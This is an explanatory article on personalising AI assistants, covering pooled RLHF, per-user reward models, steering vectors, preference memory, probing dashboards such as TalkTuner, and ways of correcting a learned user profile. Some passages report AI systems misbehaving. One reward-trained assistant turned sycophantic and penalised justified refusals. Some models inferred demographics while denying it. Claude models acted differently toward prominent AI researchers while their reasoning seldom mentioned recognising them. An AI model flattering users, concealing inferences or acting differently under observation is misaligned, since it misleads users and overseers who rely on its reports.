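Developers use the same formula to train assistants for the general public. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard method fits one reward function to everyone's pooled choices.

If half the people always choose short answers and half always choose long ones, the best-fitting reward gap between the two is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same outcome when one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones. The two styles get about equal rewards, which serves neither user. If 80% choose short answers, the best gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and training pushes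 the model towards short answers for the other 20% too. The gap depends on how many people prefer each answer, not on how strongly they prefer it.

Training an assistant on the preferences of most of its users can seriously harm a minority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students then lose information they need to afford college, in exchange for a little convenience for the majority.

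Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Suppose 55 of 100 users rank short answers first, medium second and long third, while the other 45 rank medium first, long second and short last. Short answers beat each alternative 55% of the time. Medium answers beat short ones 45% of the time and long ones always, an average of 72.5%. The pooled model therefore scores medium answers highest, although most users like short ones best. If nobody had compared long answers, short ones would have scored highest. Someone who understood this rule could also gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

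### Restoring the individual

A per-user reward model takes information about the user as an input. In Poddar and colleagues' method, an encoder network reads a handful of a user's past choices and compresses them into a latent variable $z$, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly. A second network then computes the reward $r(a, z)$ for an answer $a$, so the same answer can score well for Maya and badly for her neighbour. The encoder produces a range of plausible values for $z$, which narrows as it sees more choices. The system can therefore pick the questions that would tell it most about a new user. In simulated robot tasks, it needed only half as many questions chosen this way to perform as well as it did with random ones.

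With two artificial groups of users, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, the method correctly predicted about 75% of choices, compared with 50% for the pooled model. With four groups, the figures were 61% and 53%. The test favoured the method because Poddar and colleagues had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed.

The latent variable can also fail unnoticed. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the second network sometimes learns to ignore $z$, leaving a single reward for everyone. They tested for this by reversing every choice a user had made. A working encoder should represent this opposite user very differently. The average value of $z$ flipped its sign in successful runs but barely changed in failed ones. They use this sign flip in training to make such failures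 less common.

A simpler design gives each person a vector of weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the reward as

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^{\top} V (\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is an embedding vector for request $x$ and answer $y$, and the columns of $V$ are a few directions that all users share. If the columns were interpretable, they might represent qualities such as brevity or formality. The weights $\bar{w}$ describe the population, and $\delta_u$ is how user $u$ differs from it. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero shows what the personal part contributes.

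The personal terms made no measurable difference on two large collections of real people's choices. In Community Alignment, one of the two, the full model predicted about 67% of new choices, and removing the personal terms changed that by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same when the test included only people with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, predictions were about 1.2 points less accurate when the model learned from five of their comparisons than when it treated them as average. The method does work when people have strong individual tastes. For artificial users with opposing tastes, using each user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, while using a shared direction predicted 52%.

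This is a serious challenge to per-user reward models, because Poddar and colleagues got their encouraging results from invented users designed to disagree. It doesn't show that real people all want the same thing. Eldagla and colleagues caution that their method could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently. It might have missed conditional tastes like Maya's, since it gives each person only one fixed set of weights. But a developer can't assume that a vector for each user improves predictions just because users differ.

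An adapter can change how the model writes as well as how a reward model scores its answers, but fitting the adapter's extra parameters to one person takes data that most users haven't supplied. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reduces the data needed by merging models and inferring only each person's weights on a few dimensions of quality. It starts with equal weights as its estimate and updates them after each pairwise choice.

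### UPSHIFT: a direction for each user

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) derives such a vector for each user from ordinary follow-ups like "make it shorter" or "show the derivation".

For each past session $s$, the system takes the model's first answer and a later one, written after the user's feedback. It averages the activations over each answer and subtracts, which gives a difference $d_s = h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}$. One such difference mixes the user's taste with the topic and with any factual corrections. Averaging over $S$ sessions should cancel what varies and keep what recurs:

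$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d_s.$$

When the user asks something new, the system adds $\alpha v_u$ to the activations at one layer of the model, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's weights don't change, and the prompt doesn't include past conversations.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users, each a language model given a real person's public LinkedIn profile. Each user held 60 four-round conversations with two versions of the model Qwen3. The researchers then generated answers on ten new topics per user, with and without steering, and another language model judged pairs of answers from the user's point of view. The best version of UPSHIFT, which used the last answer in each session, raised the average Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 on the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 on the larger one. A lead of 240 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

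Almost any sizeable vector will change a model's answers, so the controls matter more than the headline result. Reversing the sign of a user's vector made the answers much worse, by about 240 rating points on the smaller model and 282 on the larger at the best setting. For five of the users, the researchers also substituted vectors from other people. The user's own vector always did better, by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger, depending on the settings, but these leads correspond to winning only about 55% to 65% of comparisons. The ratings come from different contests, so they can't be subtracted from one another, but a good part of UPSHIFT's benefit probably comes from preferences that most of the simulated users shared.

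Those preferences were guesses, because the LinkedIn profiles list jobs and biographical facts but don't describe how the person likes questions answered. One language model inferred the preferences, another judged the results from the same profile, and no real user confirmed the preferences or the judgments.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector has little room for preferences that depend on context and cannot choose between conflicting ones according to the task. If Maya asks for cuts in work documents and more detail in recipes, the differences partly cancel, and the average matches neither preference. The vectors are also specific to one version of one model. After an update, the developer may have to recompute them from the old conversations, whereas a sentence about short answers can go straight into the new model's prompt. The method also needs access to the model's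 activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through a text interface.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested vectors for 36 writing preferences on two small models. The vectors worked well for preferences that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone, but badly for rhyme and screenplay format, which matter only in certain places. Many vectors had less effect on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to create them. Every tested way of combining vectors also weakened the individual preferences as the number grew from one to four, and a real user has many more than four.

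### Learning which notes to use

A learned vector can also work alongside written notes. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, March 2026) presents VARS, which stores a user's preferences as text and uses a learned vector to choose which ones to retrieve.

A small language model first turns conversations into notes with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". It finds 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of the notes it writes are correct, so clutter builds up quickly. When a request arrives, the system ranks the candidate notes:

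$$\text{score}(m) = \text{relevance}(m, \text{request}) + z_u \cdot v_m.$$

The vector $v_m$ represents the note. The user vector $z_u$ combines a long-term part that persists between sessions with a short-term part that resets. The last term is large when the two vectors point the same way.

The system infers a rough score from −1 to 1, called a weak reward, from the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, while "thanks" or "continue" count as up to +1. The system reduces the reward if the topic has changed. A positive reward moves the user vectors towards the notes the assistant has just used, and a negative one moves them away. If the answer was bad even though a relevant note was in the prompt, the system makes only a small change, because the problem was probably in how the answer was written.

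Keywords are a crude measure. Maya might type "continue" because the answer broke off halfway, and VARS would treat that as approval. Hao and colleagues concede that the method can miss subtle feedback.

They tested VARS on maths and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, who had 43 preferences each on average and took part in 60 sessions:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's text per session (tokens) |
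|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Written reflections after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| Notes, no user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Notes with user vectors (VARS) | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

VARS did not complete significantly more tasks than an assistant that wrote itself reflections. It left fewer sessions unfinished and users typed about 7% less, though both differences were barely statistically significant. Removing the user vectors had a larger effect. Without them, the accumulating notes made the assistant hedge and lose focus, and far more sessions ran out of turns.

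It is less clear that the vectors capture individual taste. Across all pairs of users, the correlation between similarity in preferences and similarity in vectors was only 0.04. The quarter of pairs with the most similar preferences did, however, have slightly closer vectors than the quarter with the least similar preferences. In such a system, Maya could read every note, but she couldn't read the numbers used to rank them.

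### What choices reveal that words miss

Recent experiments support Rich's old argument for inferring preferences, which is that people report poorly on their own thinking. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices. The subjects could earn money from the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write carefully. An agent that saw only the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, while an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. An agent needed only two past choices to predict as well as one that had the written instructions.

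When an AI wrote the instructions in the subjects' place, the predictions were about as good as those from choices. The useful information could therefore be put into words, but people struggled to do it. Choices worked better for about half of the subjects, instructions for a quarter, and the rest saw no difference. When asked which agent should act for them, people picked the better one no more often than if they had guessed.

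*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between when people say they want help with emails and when they choose it. Fifty participants made 750 choices between scenarios. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important factor, yet it had almost no relation to their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort an email would take to write. A rule based on their stated priorities predicted 57.7% of choices, a rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, and a rule that weighted every factor equally predicted 58.9%. These differences are small, and the average ranks of urgency and effort were close, at 2.06 and 2.18. Still, a settings page that asked "Do you want help with urgent emails?" would have collected sincere answers about a factor that barely affected participants' choices.

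### Habits the user would reject

Both studies measure success by how well a system predicts what people do next, so a system that copies their mistakes scores well. In the lottery experiment, choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people with a well-known inconsistency: they prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble for a larger one, but switch to the gamble when the chances of both shrink in proportion. An agent that reproduces this pattern is more accurate, but it may not serve these people better, and some of them would presumably want an agent that didn't do it.

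An endorsed preference is one that a person would stand by on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models each user as an impulsive self and a long-run self, and counts only the long-run self's preferences as what the person actually wants. Since the impulsive self makes some of the choices, people can choose things they don't want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead asks whether the person, looking back from their later preferences, still supports how things went. The Bradley–Terry reward can't make either distinction because it is the number that best explains the choices, whatever produced them.

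Suppose the assistant mentions Maya's divorce against her wishes, and she sends a long, upset reply. A system that treats long replies as approval would record a success and raise the subject again.

The choice of signal matters a great deal when a chatbot learns from how people respond to it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes a chatbot trained to favour the kinds of message that had kept people talking. Human judges preferred some of the resulting versions overall, but the version trained on whether the user replied at all produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. Combining conversation length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

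Training on deliberate approval can also cause problems. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version that gave these reactions the most weight received 28% more of them, but its tone became bubblier and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed harder for these reactions, the model began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because few users like being refused. This system learned from many users' combined reactions, but a personal one could learn to flatter an individual in the same way, and Wang and colleagues warn that some users may prefer sycophancy or unwarranted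 confidence.

Users may not endorse a preference just because it is written down, as the email study shows, but they can at least read it and object. When an assistant has both written preferences and evidence from past behavior, which takes priority may depend on the underlying model. Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with a second model and found that Claude followed a person's instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did when the instructions and the person's past choices pointed to different lotteries.

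## Can a learned user model be read and corrected?

Researchers can choose a user attribute in advance, such as "vegetarian", and search for a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies it. They have to search because nobody can see the attribute by looking at the raw numbers. If they find a pattern, they can change those numbers and see how this affects the answers. Most of this work deals with activations, but the same methods could in principle be used on a stored user vector.

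### Reading with a probe, changing with steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from a model's internal activations. To build one for "vegetarian", they would collect conversations with people whose diets they know, run each through the model, and record the activations at one layer, meaning one stage of the model's computation. Training then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for vegetarians and low for everyone else. With activations $x$ and weights $\theta$, the probability that the user is vegetarian is

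$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they left out of training.

Real layers have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose Maya's activations are $x = (0.5, 2.0)$ and the weights are $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. The weighted sum is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, and the probe gives a probability of 0.87.

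Steering, the technique behind UPSHIFT, replaces $x$ with $x' = x + Nv$, where $v$ is the added vector and $N$ is its strength. With the probe's own weights as $v$ and $N = -3$, Maya's activations become $(-1.3, -0.4)$, the sum falls to −1.1, and the probe gives 0.25. The arithmetic guarantees this drop, so it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. But if the model then starts recommending steakhouses, the pattern probably influences its recommendations.

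The best vector for detecting an attribute may not be the best for changing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared a classifier's weights with a simpler vector, the difference between the average activations of two groups. On unfamiliar data, the classifier was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the simpler vector was better at steering the model towards them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. The best layer for detection could also be about ten layers later than the best layers for steering.

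### TalkTuner and its 19 users

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that lets ordinary users apply both techniques. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, and covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

No suitable labelled conversations existed, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900, each with a user from an assigned group. After the user's last message, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained "reading probes" on the activations at the end of that sentence. They also trained "control probes" on the activations at the end of the user's own message, which the model uses to answer the request.

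The steering test used 30 questions for each attribute, including one about how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered while steered towards contrasting groups, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its group.

| Attribute | Categories | Accuracy of reading probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 90% | 100% |
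| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 93% | 97% |

Steering sometimes changed the facts in an answer as well as its style. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its user model towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

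In TalkTuner, a panel beside the chat shows the leading category for each attribute with a confidence percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown" and updates during the conversation. Users can open a menu to see the other categories. They can also pin a category at 100% or 0%, which turns on steering, and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people tried it, 16 of them students or researchers. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chatbot, a dashboard they could only read, and a dashboard with controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about 78% of the participants' ages, genders and education levels. (The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status.)

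This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a panel that always displayed "adult, female, college and beyond" would have scored at least 82%. All the participants were adults with degrees, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

Participants still wanted to see the user model and use the controls, rating these wishes 6.1 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Five felt uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. One uneasy participant said that if the model was always there, they would rather see it and adjust it.

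Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got only eight days after setting socioeconomic status to low. A woman found that she got better answers with her gender set to male, which lowered her trust in the chatbot. A man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw that the dashboard listed him as female. The dashboard was wrong about him, but it apparently reflected the chatbot's user model accurately, since that error would explain the dresses.

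These discoveries are the strongest evidence for the dashboard, because participants found problems that the researchers hadn't anticipated. The ratings are weaker evidence. No participant saw a dashboard with random readings, so the study can't separate the value of accurate information from the appeal of having a panel to play with.

### Belief self-distillation

TalkTuner's probes were trained on conversations with invented users. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object in *Reading Between the Prompts* that these conversations conveyed each attribute mostly through stereotypes. A gender probe trained on them may therefore detect stereotypes in a language model's output about how women talk, rather than how women actually talk.

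Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, use the model's own answers instead of assigned labels. They give the model multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation and record the probability it assigns to each option. They vary the wording and rotate the options so that a general tendency to pick "A" cancels out. The resulting distribution $b_a(c)$ is the model's estimate of attribute $a$ after conversation $c$, which may be wrong about the person.

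The method then uses two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. The teacher reads the conversation, while the student sees only a question about the user. A read map $A$ compresses the teacher's activations $h_T$ into 128 numbers, and a write map $B$ adds these to the student's activations $h_S$:

$$v_{\text{user}} = A\,h_T, \qquad h_S' = h_S + B\,v_{\text{user}}.$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to make the student's answers as close as possible to $b_a(c)$. The student is not given the conversation, so all its information about this user must pass through the 128 numbers. Someone can later read those numbers with probes, or edit them and write them back through $B$.

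Holmov and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. Five of the 13 attributes are gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern the user's state of mind and way of dealing with AI, such as trust, intent, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence.

Probes on the 128 numbers recovered the models' guesses with scores of 0.66 to 0.68 out of 1 (macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally). Probes on the full activations, which contain 32 times as many numbers, scored 0.70 to 0.72, so the compression lost little of this information.

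Steering improved more. On Llama, editing the compressed vector switched the model's guess to the chosen category 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector of the same size. The advantage over ordinary steering was 23 percentage points on OLMo and 13 on Qwen, where random vectors switched 27% of guesses.

The edits also affected inferences that the researchers weren't trying to change. On Llama, the model's inferences about these 12 other attributes switched 37% of the time on average. If Maya corrected her income, the assistant might also change its inference about her education. Changing a user's inferred intent also affected how often the model refused requests, so such controls could matter for safety as well as convenience.

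The compressed vector covers only the attributes the researchers asked about. None of the 13 would reveal that an assistant had inferred Maya's divorce.

### Is the attribute encoded?

An accurate probe shows that activations contain information that predicts a label, but the probe might be responding to particular words rather than to anything about the user. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of TalkTuner's creators, describe a test of this in their lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. They compared "I have a Rolls Royce" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls Royce", and repeated the comparison with car brands from Kia upwards. A probe that reacted only to brand names would treat the two sentences alike. They concluded that their probe was responding to something about the user.

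A probe can pass that test and still fail in ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages that openly stated an attribute or gave an obvious cue to it. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. The comparison somewhat favours the probes trained on natural conversations, because the correct answer was the model's own multiple-choice guess, which those probes had learned to predict. Even so, a near-perfect score on messages with obvious cues is poor evidence that a dashboard will work in ordinary conversation.

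### Does it affect the answer?

A model can encode an attribute without using it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested film recommendations using pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one without, each ending with a request for five films. Across five models, hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations every time, while hints that the user was white never did. Where recommendations changed, larger differences in activations generally went with larger changes (correlation up to 0.87).

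A correlation doesn't establish cause, so they also removed the difference while the model was answering:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(v \cdot x)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the average difference between hinted and neutral conversations, scaled to length 1. In the example with Maya, if we used the probe's weights as $v$, setting $\alpha = 1$ would bring the weighted sum from 1.9 to 0 and the probe's output to 0.5. On Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction cut the share of recommended films stereotypically associated with the hinted race by up to 12.8 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.1. In most cases, removing the direction also worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made Mistral's recommendations more stereotyped.

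This is good evidence that the direction matters. But the largest effects came at $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the direction instead of just removing it. Maya's sum, for example, would go from 1.9 to −7.6. Yan and colleagues also can't rule out that the direction represents a topic rather than a group. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films related to it only because the subject came up.

The effect of steering also depends on which output is measured. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering often shifted a model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript but left the text it wrote almost unchanged. Holmov and colleagues' 78% covers only judgements, since it counts answers to questions about the user. They also give examples of changed stories and film recommendations, but they don't measure how often an edit changes everyday advice.

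### Does the label mean what the user thinks?

A direction in a model's activations can affect its answers and still have a misleading name. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked language models to rate what users were seeking on scales such as validation, information and objectivity. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from Llama's activations, and used the probes to steer its answers. Most labels behaved as expected. Strengthening "seeking validation", for instance, made the answers more validating. But strengthening "seeking objectivity" made them more indirect, with more hedging and vaguer suggestions. A user who increased a setting with that name to get a straight answer would get a less direct one.

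Several labels can also share nearly the same direction. In Holmov and colleagues' models, the vectors for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational style had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. Separate dashboard sliders for these four attributes would all have much the same effect.

TalkTuner's "socioeconomic status" control has a similar problem. A user who sets it to low presumably expects cheaper suggestions, but has no reason to expect a shorter holiday or a false statement about flights. A designer could test a label by asking users to predict what the control will change, then comparing their predictions with the system's answers.

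### Why asking the model isn't enough

Maya could more simply type "What do you think you know about me?" The answer may be useful, but it can leave out guesses that affect the other answers she gets.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this with simulated users who never stated their age, gender, race or social class but mentioned stereotypical foods, hobbies and character traits. When these users asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", the three models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But probes and word probabilities suggested that the models had inferred a group. After stereotypically Asian content, the probe on Gemma classified 98.8% of users as Asian, against 7.4% after neutral content. The exact figures may be unreliable because the probes were trained on explicit introductions, and this kind of training transferred badly in Holmov and colleagues' comparison.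 Some ordinary answers also suggested an inference, however. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 people, both famous and unknown (*user awareness in frontier models*). The models behaved slightly differently with prominent AI researchers, reporting on average 1.4 percentage points less confidence that they would act as they had said, and 5 points less for one researcher. Yet the reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in only 0.84% of trials, though the team saw only summaries, which may have omitted some mentions. In a comparison of 24 models, some older ones mentioned the user often (GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases), while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under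 3%.

Asking a model to list its assumptions about a user can also change its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that its next reply could become more sycophantic. They do not claim that the listed assumptions are the model's internal beliefs.

Belief self-distillation also begins by asking the model, but the model must choose among fixed options, so it can't decline or hedge. The researchers record probabilities rather than an explanation, then check whether editing the result has any effect. Another approach trains a separate decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that such a decoder identified user attributes accurately, performed better than asking the model directly, and revealed the use of hints that the model hadn't disclosed.

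### Latent Mirror, a proposal

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical application, Latent Mirror, that combines these methods. In the example, a user notices that the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks, and asks why. The application searches past conversations and the model's activations, and proposes that the assistant has inferred a chronic illness. It shows the passage that led to this inference, where the user mentioned a symptom once. The user then suppresses the inference and compares the new suggestions with the old ones.

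This would give users much of what Kay wanted for Jane and her Flipper films: the belief, the evidence for it and a way to dispute it. The comparison at the end would also test whether the inference affects the answers. But nobody has built Latent Mirror, and Huang and colleagues present it as speculation. They warn that steering vectors don't always work outside the data they came from, and that a program describing activations in words may produce made-up details. A readable profile of someone's health would also be valuable to advertisers.

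Few tools of this kind exist for non-experts. Huang and colleagues list 11 interfaces and count only TalkTuner and two related dashboards as suitable for ordinary users. Those two dashboards show the chatbot's likely behaviour instead of its model of the user.

### Four ways to correct it

The right correction depends on whether the wrong information is in the current conversation, in a component that belongs to one user, or in weights that all users share.

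| Method | What changes | What may remain | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary statements or examples | The text the model reads or, gradually, the learned numbers | The earlier cues | Several turns later, ask for advice that the attribute would affect |
| Steering | Activations, while steering is on | The conversation, the weights and perhaps a hidden trace | Compare with a random vector, and train a new probe afterwards |
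| Resetting a user's vector or adapter | Everything in that component | Old chats, written notes and shared weights | Compare the answers with those for a new account |
| Unlearning or retraining | Shared weights | General associations and, after unlearning, recoverable traces | Compare with a model that never had the data, and try to extract it |

**Contrary statements** are the only method open to every user, but they aren't fully reliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues had simulated users state their identity, then discuss things stereotypically associated with another group. Stating an identity usually reduced the effect of the stereotypes but didn't always remove it. For several groups, including non-binary and white users, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one 24% to 39%. Even on Llama, the most resistant of the three models, the probe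 predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Asking a model "What is my gender?" would be a poor check, because direct answers rarely mentioned the stereotyped group even when other measures showed its influence.

With a stored preference, contrary examples do change the learned numbers, but slowly, as Maya's six contrary choices showed.

**Steering** takes effect immediately, but it is better at replacing an assumption than removing one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards the identity the user had stated, that group became the model's most probable completion in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated nothing, they steered towards "no information", and the models' answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Stronger steering doesn't help either, because at high strengths the answers deteriorated until they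 consisted only of the group's name.

Steering can also change things the user wanted to keep. Yan and colleagues tried to remove one hint from conversations that contained two. Recommendations associated with the targeted hint fell significantly in seven of 18 tests, and in three of those seven, those associated with the other hint stayed the same. In the Qwen test described above, removing the race direction also cut age-related recommendations by about 10 points.

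A system could at least warn users when a correction is unlikely to work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that activations early in an answer can be used to predict whether steering will succeed. Even if the answer reflects the correction, that wouldn't prove that the attribute had been removed. Yan and colleagues point out that their measurements can't distinguish removal from concealment, and they didn't test whether a new probe could recover the attribute afterwards.

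**Resetting** is cleaner if the system keeps its learned preferences in a separate component, such as the personal term $\delta_u$ in Eldagla and colleagues' reward model. But Maya then loses every preference in that component, including the correct ones. The error may also come back if the system later rebuilds her vector from the same old chats, so she needs those chats excluded too. An engineer could check the reset by giving her account and a new one the same prompt with randomness turned off. If the answers differ, something else in the system still holds information about her.

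**Unlearning or retraining** is needed when a developer has trained the shared weights on a person's data. The most certain method is to retrain the model without that data, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Unlearning instead modifies the existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on the data, often through further training that makes the unwanted text less probable. This may again conceal a fact rather than remove it, so that the model stops producing it in response to one question but still produces it in response to another, or after a little more training. Ideally, testers would compare the model with one retrained without the data, but they seldom have one for a large model. They can only try many ways of extracting the fact, and failing to extract it doesn't prove that it is gone.

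Deleting someone's data from the weights also doesn't prevent guesses that never depended on it. Llama didn't need to train on a particular user's chats to associate their interests with Korean culture. A model retrained without any of Maya's conversations could still guess that she is vegetarian the next time she asks for a lentil recipe.

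## Does a readable profile cost accuracy?

A recommender that relies only on a short text profile is usually somewhat less accurate than one that uses a learned vector. Combining the two can recover the lost accuracy, but editing the text then has less effect. Most of the evidence concerns films, books and news, because researchers have large records of what people chose in those fields.

A text profile loses accuracy because it leaves things out. A year of clicks might show that Maya picks outdoor tables in spring and puts up with noise on Fridays. A vector can capture such habits without anyone naming them, while a 200-word summary has room for only a few. *Less Is Personal* (2026) argues that compressing a user's history into either a fixed text profile or trained parameters may lose details that matter only for a particular request.

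Text profiles do better when there is little data about a user. A language model has already learned a lot about what fans of slow crime dramas tend to enjoy, so one sentence about a new user can improve its recommendations considerably. A user can also record a change in text at once, whereas it took six contrary choices to reverse Maya's learned preference for short answers.

### How researchers score a recommender

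The usual test hides some of each person's past choices, has the system rank a list of items, and checks how high the hidden choices rank. One common score is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its simplest form, each hidden choice at position $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to a total, which is then divided by the best possible total. If the only hidden choice is a film Maya liked, the system scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh. NDCG@20 counts only the top 20 positions. Another score, AUC, is the probability that a random item she chose ranks above a random item she didn't choose, so guessing gives 50%.

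These scores only partly apply to assistants. An assistant writes an answer instead of picking one from a catalogue, so there is seldom a hidden correct choice to score it against. Rare failures also barely change an average score. An assistant that followed Maya's booking rule 99 times in 100 would score very well, even if the one failure lost her a deposit.

### Five sentences about a person's taste

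Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, measured how much accuracy a film recommender loses when users can read and correct its model of them. Their system weights tags such as "action" by the user's average rating of films with that tag. It also weights pairs of tags, so it can state that someone dislikes science fiction unless it involves space exploration. The fully transparent version uses only the five statements it shows the user, while the partly transparent version shows the same five but uses every statement it could derive.

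The researchers first hid a fifth of the ratings from 1,000 users in MovieLens-20M, a public collection of film ratings. Even with all its statements, the tag system scored an NDCG of 0.228, compared with 0.359 for the best conventional recommender and 0.214 for a list of popular films. But recommending a film the user hadn't rated counted as a mistake, and such films made up at least three quarters of every method's top ten.

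In a follow-up study, 122 people rated films, reviewed their five statements and rated 20 recommendations. Nearly all the films in each method's top five now had a rating.

| Recommender | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| Conventional recommender (BPR-SLIM) | 0.624 |
| Most popular films | 0.721 |
| Five statements | 0.543 |
| All statements | 0.663 |
| Five statements plus popularity | 0.748 |
| All statements plus popularity | 0.782 |

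Limiting the system to the five statements lowered its score by 18% when it did not use popularity and by 4% when it did. The smaller drop is limited evidence that a readable profile preserves accuracy, because a popularity list that ignored the user's tastes already scored 0.721.

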